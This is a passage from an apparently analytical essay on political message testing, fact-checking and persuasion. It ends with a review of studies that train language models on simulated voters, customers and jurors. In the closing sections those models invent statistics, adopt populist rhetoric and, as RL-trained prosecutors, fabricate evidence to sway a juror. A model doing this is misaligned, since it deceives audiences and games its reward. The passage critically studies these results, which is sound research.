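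The size of σ depends on how much people's answers vary. Suppose the answers have a standard deviation of 25 points on the 100-point scale after adjusting for party and other background. An ad's error is then 25 divided by the square root of its number of viewers, or 0.93 points for the average presidential ad, which had 717 viewers. Error in the placebo group shifts all the ads' estimates equally, so it does not affect which one wins. The table applies these assumptions to a choice among five ads, using the spread within single experiments and the average number of viewers per ad in each group of races.

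| Winner's lead over the average ad, in points | 2018 | 2020 downballot | 2020 presidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| True lead if the test had no error | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| True lead with a realistic test | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Lead in the test results | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

In 2018, a test of this kind would have captured most of the available gain. In the presidential race, an ad that appeared 1.2 points better than average would have been only about 0.1 points better. Comparing two presidential ads, the test would have ranked the better one first about 61 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent in 2018.

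A campaign with more money can reduce the error. Hewitt and colleagues simulated Senate campaigns and found that the best strategy was to spend 10 to 13 percent of the media budget on making and testing extra ads. A campaign with $1 million would gain about 1,600 votes, and one with $5 million about 15,200. At the costs they assume, $500,000 would pay for 15 ads and 110,000 respondents, whereas the average experiment in the archive had about four ads and 3,400 respondents. The simulations probably overstate the gain a little because they use the full spread of effects, which is somewhat larger than the spread within experiments. But the main conclusion, that testing helps rich campaigns most, does not depend on the exact size of the gain.

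### From a survey answer to a vote

The *Online Appendix* uses other researchers' estimates of television advertising's effects to calculate that seeing an ad once on television changes votes by very roughly a hundredth as much as seeing it in a survey changes stated vote intention. For a Senate race, that is about 0.015 points per television viewing.

If the shrinkage affected all ads in the same proportion, the best ad in the survey would still be the best on television. Hewitt and colleagues rely on this assumption and acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody has tested it. But one ad might make a strong first impression that fades within days, while another has a weaker effect that lasts. A campaign that surveyed viewers immediately would then pick the wrong ad.

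Researchers tested 84 videos about policy issues twice, at least six months apart, which gives some evidence on how well rankings last. After correction for chance error, the correlation between the first and second results was 1.00 for videos supporting an immigration bill, 0.83 for videos on various progressive causes and 0.20 for videos against a universal basic income. These estimates are so imprecise that only the 0.83 is clearly above zero. In two of the three sets, the video that won the first test also beat the average video in the retest. This is mildly encouraging for campaigns, but the videos did not promote candidates, and no opponent was trying to answer them.

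*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones. Field experiments randomly assign real voters to receive a campaign's mail, calls, visits or ads and then measure whom they support. The average effect on which candidate people chose in general elections was zero. Contact many months before an election often persuaded people when researchers measured the result immediately, but the effect faded before election day. Close to the election, the same methods usually had no effect even at first.

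Kalla and Broockman attribute this to how much voters already know. Months before an election, a campaign can raise a point that voters have not yet considered. By election day, voters have heard the arguments from both sides, and most decide by the candidates' party labels. Consistent with this explanation, campaigns did persuade voters in primaries and ballot measures, which lack party labels. A few general-election campaigns also persuaded voters when they faced a candidate with unusually unpopular positions and spent heavily on identifying persuadable voters.

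An average effect of zero is compatible with the tiny television effects in the *Online Appendix*. Kalla and Broockman had less evidence on television than on personal contact, and experiments of this kind could easily miss an effect of 0.015 points. Whether the effect is zero or tiny, a message test selects messages for a reaction that may be mostly gone when people vote.

### Guessing, testing and testing again

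Campaigns have reason to test despite these limits, because the alternative is to guess. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, asked political professionals and members of the public to predict the effects of 172 written messages on 21 issues. Both groups did barely better than chance. In AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, Joshua Kalla concludes that the people who write these messages have "fairly poor intuitions" about them. Grow Progress, which sells message tests, presents the finding as proof that testing is crucial in *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?*

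When consultants choose drafts by instinct, their choices are close to random with respect to persuasive effect, so they can't reliably choose a misleading draft for its persuasiveness. A test shows them which drafts persuade, so if misleading drafts persuade better, testing can make consultants more likely to choose them.

The practice spread quickly. Swayable tested ads in 6 of the 30 closest House races in 2018 and in 20 of the 36 closest in 2022. For the 2026 midterms, it recommends testing concepts first, then messages, then finished ads. It says clients often reach the top 10 percent of ads by "testing, refining, and testing again." It also suggests that when an issue tests badly, the campaign may simply not have found its best message yet.

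Testing more drafts or running more rounds increases the optimization pressure. A single small test selects weakly, but a year of repeated tests could select much more strongly if writers carry over what made earlier winners succeed.

Swayable also reports that the top 10 percent of ads persuade people whatever the issue. Chance error explains part of that result. If every ad had the same effect and 717 viewers, the top tenth would still appear about 1.6 points better than average, under the same assumption about how much answers vary. To show that the best ads are as good as they appeared, the company would have to test them again on new respondents.

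### What simulated voters would have to predict

A campaign could also test its ads on simulated voters instead of paying real respondents. The simulated voters would be useful if they ranked the ads in roughly the order real voters would.

To help a campaign choose between ads, simulated voters must do more than predict a group's average opinion, and even a high correlation between simulated and real effects can mislead. A forecaster could sort ads into three groups, the 2018 races, the 2020 downballot races and the presidential race, and always predict the group's average effect. Across the Swayable archive, these forecasts would have a correlation of about 0.6 with the ads' true effects, because the 2018 ads were much more persuasive. Yet every ad in an experiment would get the same forecast, which would not help a campaign choose between them. A fair test of simulated voters would therefore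 compare ads from the same experiment, ideally from an election too recent to be in the model's training data.

By that measure, simulated voters might not need to be very accurate to compete with real tests. The expected gain from picking the best of five scripts is 1.16 × τ × r, where r is the correlation between predicted and true effects within an experiment. A realistic test in the presidential race has an r of only about 0.33, compared with 0.74 in the 2018 races. Simulated voters with an r of 0.33 would therefore match the real presidential test, and they would make it practical to compare many more scripts. With 100 scripts instead of five, the expected gain would roughly double, from 0.13 points to 0.27.

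Tests with real respondents and tests with simulated voters make different errors, however. Error in a real test is mostly random, unrelated to what the ad claims, and shrinks with more respondents. Simulated voters share the biases of the model that plays them. If the model overrates confident statistics, a thousand simulated voters will overrate them as much as twenty would, and a campaign that compares 100 scripts will tend to pick one full of them. The same concern applies when developers use simulated voters to train a model, as El and Zou did.

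### Accuracy, which nobody coded

The research assistants rated 30 features of the ads, but accuracy was not one of them. They recorded whether an ad gave facts, how specific the facts were, whether they seemed new and whether the ad cited a source. An ad can do all of this and still mislead, for example by citing a real newspaper story about a vote while leaving out what else was in the bill. The archive therefore cannot show whether testing moved campaigns toward accurate messages, away from them, or neither.

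The spread of effects sets a rough limit on how much one round of testing could have changed how often campaigns aired misleading ads. Suppose 20 percent of a campaign's possible drafts are misleading, and it tests five drafts under the realistic conditions described above. If misleading drafts did better, and being misleading explained all the variance in ads' true effects, testing would raise the chance of airing a misleading ad from 20 percent to about 38 percent in the presidential race and 64 percent in the 2018 races. If it explained a tenth of the variance, the chance would rise to about 25 percent and 32 percent, respectively. Testing could also lower the chance if voters recognized false claims and disliked them.

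Fact-checkers could supply the missing ratings by watching all 617 videos. In the presidential race, the estimates for most features have a standard error of 0.1 or 0.2 points, so a half-point advantage for misleading ads would probably have been detectable. The 2018 estimates are much less precise, so even an advantage of one or two points could have gone unnoticed. Swayable shares the data without identifying its clients, so outside researchers would need the company's help to match each result to the claims in the ad. They would also miss the scripts that consultants rejected before filming and never tested on an audience.

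## How accurate tested campaign messages have been, and what kept them accurate

Fact-checkers have rated many political claims, but they rarely know how those claims performed in a message test. Records of both the testing and the fact-checking exist for one phrase, "government takeover of health care". In April 2009 the Republican consultant Frank Luntz tested language for opposing President Barack Obama's health care plan, and his leaked memo on the results included the phrase. In December 2010 the fact-checking site PolitiFact named it the Lie of the Year.

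### What Luntz tested

Luntz's 28-page memo, which a blogger reprinted as *Frank Luntz's new healthcare playbook for GOP* (2009), draws on polls and dial sessions covering about 30 messages. He doesn't report how many people took part. He asked people which phrases they agreed with, which consequences would frighten or anger them, and which reason for opposing Obama's plan was best. The memo includes no questions about whether a statement about the plan was true.

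Luntz recommended "Washington takeover" over "Washington control" because takeovers "are like coups" and lead to dictators and a loss of freedom. He also preferred "government takeover" to "government run". The memo gives no score for any of these phrases, so readers can't tell how large the difference was. The preference may have come from a poll, from the dials or from Luntz's own judgment.

He does give scores for related phrases, and they depended heavily on wording. When people picked the two most frightening phrases from a list of seven, "healthcare rationing" came first with 44 percent. When they chose among eight possible consequences, rationing came seventh with 14 percent, and "the government will decide what treatment I can or can't have" came first with 43 percent. Luntz comments that the winner is rationing "by a better name", so by his own account the same idea drew three times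 the response when he reworded it.

The step most likely to make the message inaccurate came after the survey. When asked which consequence of government involvement in health care would anger them more, 44 percent of respondents chose waiting weeks or months for treatment. Luntz then turned this fear into a prediction, advising Republicans to tell voters that the Democrats' plan "will deny people treatments they need and make them wait". The respondents could not have known whether the plan would cause delays, and the Democrats had not yet introduced their main bills.

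### What PolitiFact ruled

In a 2009 interview for the public radio program On the Media, Mike Pesca asked Luntz whether "government takeover" was accurate. Luntz replied that it depended on what happened to the "public option", a proposed government insurance plan that would compete with private ones. Democrats dropped the public option before Obama signed the law in March 2010, so the phrase no longer had the support Luntz had offered for it.

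Republicans kept using the phrase anyway. Adair and Holan (2010), in *PolitiFact's Lie of the Year*, counted more than 90 uses on the website of John Boehner, the House Republican leader, and more than 200 on the Republican National Committee's site. Interviewers seldom objected, and Boehner used it five times in one television appearance without being challenged. A tested phrase can become less accurate without anyone rewriting it when the facts change after the test but the phrase still appeals to the audience.

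Adair and Holan concluded that the phrase was "simply not true". To them, "takeover" suggested a European system in which the government owns the hospitals and employs the doctors. Under the new law, most people would keep private insurance through their employers, and others would buy it from private companies with the help of tax credits. PolitiFact had rated five versions of the claim during 2010, three of them "Pants on Fire", its lowest rating, and the other two "False".

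Republicans answered that the law increased federal regulation and required people to buy insurance, and both points were correct. Boehner's spokesman said the law "will result in" a takeover, which is a prediction and harder to check. *Lie of the Year generates more discussion* (Adair, 2011) also mentions objections to the ruling from *The Wall Street Journal* and from the *Oklahoman*, which argued that the law was planting the seeds of a takeover.

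The dispute is about what "takeover" means. The phrase was inaccurate as a description of who would own hospitals and sell insurance. If it was a loose name for heavier regulation, it was spin, because it exaggerated a real change. It misled people on either reading, but a fact-checker can point to a plain error only in the first.

The phrase is older than Luntz's testing. Adair and Holan note that politicians and health industry officials had warned of a government takeover for decades, and that Republicans used the phrase widely against President Bill Clinton's health plan in the early 1990s. Luntz's work probably helped it displace the alternatives, but not all of those were more accurate. FactCheck.org, another fact-checking group, rejected both "government-run" and "government takeover" as descriptions of President Obama's plan. "Government control" would have been easier to defend.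 The documents therefore show that Luntz chose the most alarming of several descriptions, at least two of which were misleading, but they don't show how often Republicans would have said "takeover" without him.

They also don't show how many people the phrase persuaded. In a March 2010 Bloomberg poll, 53 percent agreed that the plan amounted to a government takeover. Adair and Holan write that the phrase played an important role in shaping opinion, but the poll had no control group that had never heard it. People who already disliked the plan would also have been more likely to agree.

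### Where the tests favored accuracy

Adair and Holan describe the memo as being about "salesmanship, not substance", and most of it is. But a few results gave Republicans a reason to be accurate. About 70 percent of respondents thought the health care system was in crisis or needed significant revisions, so Luntz warned that denying the crisis would be a "credibility killer". People, even Republicans, also reacted badly whenever he tested language that criticized Obama by name. That result gave Republicans a reason to avoid personal attacks, though it had little to do with accuracy.

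Luntz also advised Republicans to collect five striking facts showing better cure rates in the United States than in Canada and Britain. He added that "the facts must be accurate", because his research showed that such information would move people. But directly below this advice he printed, without a source, a senator's claim that Americans have a 50 percent higher cure rate for cancer than anybody else in the world.

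Respondents could compare a statement about the health care crisis with their own medical bills, but they had nothing to compare the cancer figure with. A false denial of the crisis could therefore score poorly in the tests, while an invented cure rate would probably have scored as well as a real one. This fits the earlier calculation, in which misleading drafts lose their advantage once raters are likely to know the truth.

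Other results gave Republicans a reason to be less candid. Many opposed the plan because they believed in free markets, but 60 percent of respondents called the existing system too profit-driven, and under 7 percent blamed high costs on a lack of private competition. Luntz told Republicans to stop making economic arguments and to talk about patients and doctors. A politician who followed this advice could say nothing false and still hide the main reason for his position. Luntz acknowledged the trade-off, writing that campaigning simply against government health care "may be accurate, and it may be ideologically sound," but had left the party at least 20 points behind on the issue.

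### "Death tax" and other labels

Time's *How Republicans Should Talk About Health Care* credits Luntz with persuading Republicans to replace "estate tax" with "death tax". The new label is harder to fault than "government takeover", since a death does trigger the tax. *Health Beat*, a health policy blog, objected in *Spinning Health Care Reform* that people who die are not the ones who pay. In 2009 the tax applied only to estates above $3.5 million, or $7 million for a couple, and the blog put the number of affected estates at 6,200. About 2.4 million Americans died that year, so the tax applied to roughly one death in 400.

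Someone who hears "death tax" could easily think, wrongly, that it applies to most families. The label states nothing false, though, so a fact-checker will find no error. (The blog's preferred name, "inheritance tax", is also imprecise, because the federal government taxes the estate before the heirs receive it.) In this case, the consultant chose between two names for the same tax, which changed the framing but not the facts.

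Democrats tested labels as well. KFF Health News' *War Of Words On Health Reform* describes a 2009 online survey in which 1,200 people used dials to react to phrases from both sides of the health care debate. The pollster Celinda Lake and the Herndon Alliance, a liberal group, then urged advocates to promise "an American solution" and "peace of mind". According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Lake also told activists never to say "Medicare for all" and to say "choice of public and private plans" instead.

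Those two phrases describe different policies. The tested phrase was the more accurate one for an activist who wanted a mixture of public and private insurance, but it concealed the goal of an activist who hoped the plan would lead to a single government program. The dial scores would have been the same in both cases, because the people turning the dials did not know what the speaker wanted.

Luntz told Pesca that his advice was "not a matter of changing their principles", only of changing the tone. The political scientists Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro had argued in *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000) that politicians use polls mainly for this purpose. In their account, politicians choose a policy for their own reasons, then use polls and focus groups to find the words most likely to win support for it. Jacobs and Shapiro call the result "crafted talk".

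Their main evidence concerns Clinton's health plan of 1993 and 1994. After interviewing officials and studying internal White House documents, they concluded that Clinton and his advisers chose the plan's main features before they used polls to help present it. They also cite evidence that government policy matched majority opinion less often in the 1980s and early 1990s than in the two decades before. If polling had mostly led politicians to adopt popular positions, the match should have improved as polling spread.

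Officials have a reason to tell interviewers they did not follow the polls, so the internal documents are stronger evidence. But even those documents might not show a policy that Clinton never considered because he expected the public to dislike it. The loss of responsiveness could also have other causes, such as stronger pressure from party activists and donors.

If Jacobs and Shapiro are right that politicians usually choose a policy before testing how to present it, the danger to accuracy differs from the one in the pandering models, where an official adopts a policy she knows to be wrong. A politician with a fixed policy can vary only the wording, the emphasis and the supporting claims. Testing then finds the version that best moves people toward his conclusion, and the result is spin if the evidence doesn't support that conclusion.

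### Emails tested on opens

The main test of a fundraising email is whether the recipient opens it, which they decide before reading it. For *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails*, Mathur, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected more than 300,000 emails that over 3,000 campaigns and political organizations sent during the 2020 election cycle. They measured six tactics that senders used to get people to open the emails.

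Three of the tactics deceive recipients through the layout of the email program. For example, a sender might fill in the "from" field so that the email looks like part of a conversation the recipient has already joined. The median active sender used such tactics 5 percent of the time. The other three tactics, which include sensational clickbait, exploit curiosity or pressure the recipient without directly deceiving anyone. The median active sender used these 37 percent of the time. The body of an email may also contain false promises, such as misleading claims that someone will match the recipient's donation.

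Mathur and colleagues collected emails at different locations in the United States and showed that senders refine these tactics through A/B testing. This is closer to evidence of causation than anything in the Luntz documents, because the senders were experimenting with the manipulative features themselves. But the researchers did not have the campaigns' test results, so they could not tell from the emails alone whether the more deceptive version usually won, or whether senders would have been more honest without the tests.

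There is good reason to suspect that testing did harm here. If a recipient opens an email because she thinks it is a reply to her own message, the campaign counts it the same as an open from someone who wants to read the email. She discovers the trick only after the campaign has recorded her open as approval.

Email tests also identify the better message much more reliably than tests of video ads do. Suppose a campaign sends two subject lines to 50,000 people each, and about 20 percent open the email. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.25 percentage points, so a subject line with a true advantage of one point would almost always win. Swayable's tests of presidential ads were far less reliable. A campaign that emails its list every day can also repeat the test daily at almost no cost.

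The 5 percent figure suggests that something limited the use of disguised "from" lines. If they reliably got more people to open emails and nothing discouraged their use, they should have been far more common after so much testing. Senders may have feared spam filters or complaints, or the tricks may have stopped working once people recognized them. Clickbait, which breaks no obvious rule, was much more common.

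### How often politicians get facts wrong

Fact-checkers' ratings are a poor guide to how often political statements are false, because reporters choose statements that seem newsworthy or doubtful. *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2014) followed 1,169 state legislators for about 11 weeks before the 2012 election. PolitiFact's state affiliates rated only 26 of them, and 18 of the 26 received at least one rating of "half true" or worse. These figures do not show that two-thirds of what the legislators said was misleading.

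Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026), in *Fact-Checking Politicians*, came closer to an audit. They gathered every statement by selected Italian members of parliament carried by the country's main news agencies, used software to pick out those a fact-checker could verify, and had the fact-checking organization Pagella Politica identify the incorrect ones. Their three samples together cover 86 politicians and 62,918 statements. Of these, 2,257 (fewer than 4 percent) were verifiable, and 448 of the verifiable statements (about 20 percent) were incorrect.

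The Italian politicians were speaking to the press, and most of their remarks had probably never been tested, so the 20 percent figure is useful as a baseline for judging an audit of tested ads but is not an error rate for tested messages. Much political language, including labels like "death tax", can't be fact-checked, as the other 96 percent of the statements show.

### Warning and exposing politicians

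Outsiders can penalize an inaccuracy that a test audience fails to notice. During the 2012 presidential campaign, one candidate's pollster dismissed this threat, saying, "We're not going to let our campaign be dictated by fact checkers." Nyhan and Reifler also quote the Republican media consultant Rick Wilson, who took it more seriously. He said that consultants had less and less latitude in ads and now had to ask how to "deliver a message that will move the numbers" without several days of criticism from PolitiFact. In other words, he wanted the message that tested best among those that fact-checkers would not criticize.

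To test whether the threat works, Nyhan and Reifler randomly divided their legislators, who came from nine states with a PolitiFact affiliate, into three groups of about 390. One group received three letters between August and October. The letters reminded them that PolitiFact operated in their state, described how a bad rating could damage their reputation and chances of reelection, and included two examples of "Pants on Fire" rulings. A second group received letters that mentioned only a study of politicians' accuracy, and the third received nothing.

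The second and third groups did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them.

| Legislators criticized before the election | Warned about fact-checkers | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact rating of "half true" or worse | 4 (1.0%) | 14 (1.8%) |
| Accuracy questioned in news articles or blogs | 1 (0.3%) | 8 (1.0%) |
| Either of these | 5 (1.3%) | 22 (2.8%) |

The warning cut the combined rate by about half, but the result is based on only 27 legislators. The difference in PolitiFact ratings alone was not statistically significant. The combined difference was significant in a one-sided test, which checks only whether the letters helped, but would have narrowly missed the usual threshold in a two-sided test. If three more of the warned legislators had drawn criticism, their group's rate would have risen to about 2 percent.

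The warned legislators did not appear in fewer news articles or put less material on their websites, so the letters did not seem to silence them. But Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge that the legislators may have made fewer specific factual claims. Public criticism is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because a legislator can avoid it by being vague.

A later study found only limited evidence that such warnings improve accuracy. *Fact-checking as a deterrent* (2023) describes a conceptual replication, which tests the same idea by a somewhat different method. The researchers sent legislators a similar warning, based on a partnership between local media and fact-checking organizations, then examined the accuracy of the legislators' Twitter posts around Donald Trump's first impeachment trial. Nyhan and Reifler's finding is therefore a promising result from one election and may not hold in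 others.

Mattozzi and colleagues tested public fact-checks, a stronger measure than a warning. Each week for 10 weeks in 2021, they randomly chose one politician from those in a 55-person sample who had made an incorrect statement the week before. Pagella Politica published a fact-check of one of that politician's incorrect statements and tagged the politician on Twitter. The researchers also advertised a video of each fact-check around the parliament building so the other politicians would know fact-checkers were active. Ten politicians received a fact-check, and the other 45 served as a comparison.

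| Statements per politician per week | Average before the fact-check | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0.67 | −0.38 |
| Correct | 1.07 | −0.04 |
| All verifiable | 1.73 | −0.42 |
| All statements | 52.2 | −6.5 |

Incorrect statements fell by more than half, and the effect lasted up to eight weeks. Part of this decline would have happened anyway, because the researchers fact-checked politicians who had just made an error, and someone who has had an unusually bad week will probably have a better one next. A fairer estimate compares them only with politicians who had also made an incorrect statement the week before. By this measure, politicians who received a fact-check made 0.27 fewer incorrect statements per week. The estimate is uncertain because the treated group had only ten politicians, but Mattozzi and colleagues obtained similar results in a pilot study and in a separate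 set of observational data.

Politicians said less rather than replacing their incorrect statements with correct ones, and a larger share of what they said was unverifiable. Mattozzi and colleagues suggest that the politicians chose more ambiguous language to avoid scrutiny. But the averages in the table point more toward politicians saying less than toward them being vaguer. They imply that unverifiable statements also fell, by about six a week, and that their share rose only from about 96.7 to 97.1 percent.

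The politicians' motives are harder to establish. Those who had already received a fact-check during the previous year reacted to a new one at least as strongly as the others did, whereas they should have reacted less if they had simply been learning from honest mistakes. Members of the same party also didn't become more careful when a colleague received a fact-check. Mattozzi and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that each additional bad rating does more damage than the last, whether to a politician's standing with voters, his standing with future employers or his self-image.

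Neither experiment selected politicians who were using tested messages. Nyhan and Reifler chose state legislators partly because a single bad story makes up a large share of their coverage and they can't afford much advertising to counter it. A presidential campaign has more to gain from repeating a phrase that has tested well, and it receives so much coverage that one bad rating may hardly matter.

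### Corrections that change beliefs but not votes

Voters could restrain campaigns too, if they turned against candidates whose claims proved false. *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2022) reports eight experiments run during the last two months of the 2020 election campaign. The researchers showed people misinformation and corrections, then questioned them again later. Misinformation made people's factual beliefs less accurate, and fact-checks made them more accurate, though the improvement partly faded with time. The effects on people's attitudes were minuscule.

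Earlier experiments had found the same pattern for individual candidates. Briony Swire, Adam Berinsky and colleagues (2017) corrected false statements that Trump had made on the campaign trail. His supporters then believed the statements less but did not change how they planned to vote.

An experiment by Oscar Barrera, Sergei Guriev and colleagues (2020) bears more directly on whether misleading claims persuade better than accurate ones. During the 2017 French presidential campaign, they showed some voters misleading claims that Marine Le Pen, the far-right candidate, had made about refugees. Others saw the official facts, and a third group saw both. Le Pen's claims were highly persuasive. Adding the facts improved people's knowledge but did not reduce their support for her. Seeing only the facts did not reduce support either, even though they contradicted her claims. The researchers suggest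 that any discussion of refugees made immigration matter more to people when they decided how to vote.

If that explanation is right, some of the persuasive effect came from the topic rather than the falsehood, and an accurate message on the same topic might have done nearly as well. A campaign could find out by testing an accurate version of each misleading ad. But consultants have little reason to write one if the misleading ad has already scored well and a correction would lose the campaign few votes.

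Nyhan and Reifler's letters warned legislators that a bad rating could hurt them at the polls, and legislators seem to have become more careful. But the experiments with voters suggest that corrections reduce support for candidates only slightly, at least when voters already know the candidates and have a party to be loyal to. Some of the deterrent effect may therefore depend on politicians overestimating how much voters will punish them. Campaigns could easily correct that mistake by showing respondents an ad followed by the likely fact-check and checking whether the ad still works.

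## Training models on simulated audiences

Campaign records rarely show both how an audience reacted to every draft and how accurate each draft was. Researchers who train a language model on a simulated audience can collect both. They can have the model write as many drafts as they want, have other models choose between them, and compare every draft with the facts the model was given. El and Zou ran experiments of this kind on campaign speeches, sales pitches and social media posts.

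### Speeches for 20 simulated voters

El and Zou trained two models of about 8 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the election task, each model received the biographies of 1,024 congressional candidates and wrote two one-paragraph speeches for each, with instructions to stay faithful to the biography while making the speech as compelling as possible. Twenty simulated voters, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, then read both speeches, wrote their thoughts and picked one. Their prompt described an election between two candidates, although both speeches were about the same person.

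Each voter had a persona from a published set of character biographies. The paper's examples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered British actor from *Galaxy Quest*. The personas make the voters differ from one another, but they aren't a sample of any electorate.

The researchers used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce whichever of two speeches most voters preferred, along with the reasoning it had written before that speech. In text feedback, it also learned to predict what all 20 voters had written about both speeches. The trained models then wrote speeches for 1,024 other candidates, and GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, graded them.

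GPT-4o checked whether each speech contained numbers or statistics that were not in the prompt. El and Zou call this disinformation, but it is a narrow kind of fabrication. The check would miss a made-up endorsement and might flag a harmless figure that the speechwriting model had worked out from dates in the biography. GPT-4o also checked for charged populist language, such as "take back" or "the system is broken".

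| Model and training | Speeches with invented numbers | Speeches with populist language | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 5.70% | 26.69% | – |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 6.97% | 30.01% | 52.4% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 7.23% | 29.87% | 53.0% |
| Llama, untrained | 5.08% | 23.02% | – |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.41% | 24.45% | 54.2% |
| Llama, text feedback | 6.41% | 24.97% | 54.9% |

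Both faults became more common in all four trained models, but the changes were modest in absolute terms. Rejection fine-tuning raised the number of speeches with invented figures, out of 1,024, from about 58 to 71 for Qwen and from about 52 to 66 for Llama. The trained models won between 52.4% and 54.9% of their contests with the untrained ones.

The abstract gives the increases in harmful content in relative terms, which makes the trade-off look worse, and it combines election figures from different training runs. It pairs a 4.9 percent gain in vote share with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric. The gain comes from Llama trained with text feedback, but both increases come from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. With text feedback, Llama's increases were 26.2 percent for invented numbers and 8.5 percent for populist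 rhetoric, so the mismatch exaggerates only the rise in populist rhetoric. The sales figures also mix runs, pairing Llama's gain from rejection fine-tuning with its rise in misrepresentation from text feedback. El and Zou published the paper in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference, with the same figures in the abstract as in the October 2025 preprint.

### Weak selection and small samples

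One reason the changes are small is that choosing the better of two drafts, once, is weak selection. Let p be the share of speeches with invented numbers before training, and w the probability that such a speech beats one without them. If the model learns to write exactly like the winners, the share after training is:

p + p(1 − p)(2w − 1)

Even if invented numbers won every time, Qwen's share could rise only from 5.7 to about 11 percent. The actual rises under rejection fine-tuning correspond to a win rate, w, of about 62 percent for Qwen and 64 percent for Llama. For populist language, w would be about 58 percent for Qwen and 54 percent for Llama. Preferences this mild could do much more damage over many rounds of training or with more drafts to choose from.

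These estimates assume that the voters' choices caused the whole change, which is uncertain. El and Zou compared their trained models with untrained ones, but not with models fine-tuned on randomly chosen speeches. Fine-tuning a model on its own writing might change how often it invents numbers, regardless of which speeches the voters prefer. Qwen's sales pitches give some reason to suspect this. After rejection fine-tuning, the share of misleading pitches rose from 0.91 to 1.43 percent, but Qwen's win rate rose by only 0.08 points.

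The rise in invented numbers could also be due to chance. The published rates are averages over three grading runs. If those runs graded the same 1,024 speeches, the difference between two models' rates has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so chance could easily produce a 1.3-point rise in either model alone. The fact that both models' rates rose is somewhat stronger evidence of a real increase.

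### A different audience and a counterexample

El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated voters described only by age, sex, education level, income and whether they lived in an urban or rural area. Training on these voters raised the win rates further, to between 54.0 and 57.1 percent in the election task. Populist language again became more common in every run. The rate of invented numbers did not change on average. Qwen's rate fell by 12 percent with rejection fine-tuning and rose by 8 percent with text feedback, while Llama's rose by 2 percent with either method. Models can therefore gain more approval than in the original experiment without inventing more numbers.

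The researchers suggest that populist language appeals to people of all demographic groups, whereas invented numbers may appeal to traits such as worldview, which appear in a biography but not in a demographic profile. But these rates also vary for reasons unrelated to the audience. Untrained Llama, which neither audience had influenced, used populist language in 23.0 percent of speeches in the first experiment and 20.9 percent in the second. That 2.1-point gap is larger than the rise after either kind of training in the first experiment. The populism result is still fairly solid for Llama, because all four trained versions used populist language in 23.9 to 25.0 percent of speeches, more than the untrained model did in either experiment.

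The largest number in the abstract is less robust. On social media, where the models wrote posts about news articles, Qwen's disinformation rate rose 188.6 percent with text feedback, from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. With the demographic audience, it rose only 77 percent, from 2.70 to 4.79 percent, because the untrained model happened to invent more numbers.

Llama, by contrast, invented numbers less often after training on audience approval in the same task. Invented numbers appeared in 7.78 percent of its posts before training, 6.64 percent after rejection fine-tuning and 5.53 percent after text feedback. Both trained versions still beat the untrained model, with win rates of 52.8 and 52.4 percent.

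The formulas from Shapira and colleagues allow for such a result. Llama's posts with invented numbers may have been worse in other ways, or the simulated users may have liked numbers only up to a point. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that the same audience and approval signal can push two models of similar size in different directions.

### Populism beside falsehood

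El and Zou count populist language as misalignment because, they argue, it oversimplifies issues, erodes trust in institutions and divides people into opposing camps. They concede that populism can reflect genuine public sentiment. A speech can use populist language without making false statements, and GPT-4o did not check whether the speech was spin.

In one example, the untrained model calls a candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution", while both trained versions write that the candidate opposes "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". Since two separately trained models used the same words, the phrase probably came from the candidate's biography. If so, training taught the models to choose the most combative line in the material, as a consultant might after a message test, rather than to invent an enemy for the candidate.

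GPT-4o's grading adds further uncertainty. Human annotators checked 20 examples for each fault and agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of the 20 election speeches checked for invented numbers. That shows the grading is reasonable, but 20 examples don't give a precise enough error rate to confirm a rise from 5.7 to 7.0 percent.

### Prosecutors rewarded for moving a juror

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) applied much stronger pressure and found a much larger effect in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They trained language models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, whose trial records cover 1674 to 1913. Each case includes a numbered list of evidence, so a reader can check whether the prosecutor made something up.

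The prosecutor, usually Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, receives the list and sends the juror three messages. The juror, played by the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, doesn't receive the list and replies to each message with its reasons and a probability that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor's reward is the juror's final probability minus its initial one, plus a small bonus for following the required format. The prosecutor's prompt includes the sentence "Be honest about what you present", but the reward doesn't depend on honesty.

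Wei and colleagues trained each model with 100 steps of reinforcement learning on 1,121 cases and tested it on 100 others. They used a neutral juror who starts with a 50 percent probability of guilt, and a stubborn one who starts at 10 percent and demands overwhelming evidence.

Training raised the average shift in the stubborn juror's belief from 49 to 86 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and from 37 to 86 for Qwen3-8B. This left the juror about 96 percent certain of guilt on average. An average that high leaves little room for certainty to vary between strong and weak cases, so by the end of training the juror's opinion was almost useless as a measure of the strength of the evidence.

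Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. After training, Qwen3-4B fabricated at least one claim in 73 percent of games with the neutral juror and in nearly all games with the stubborn juror.

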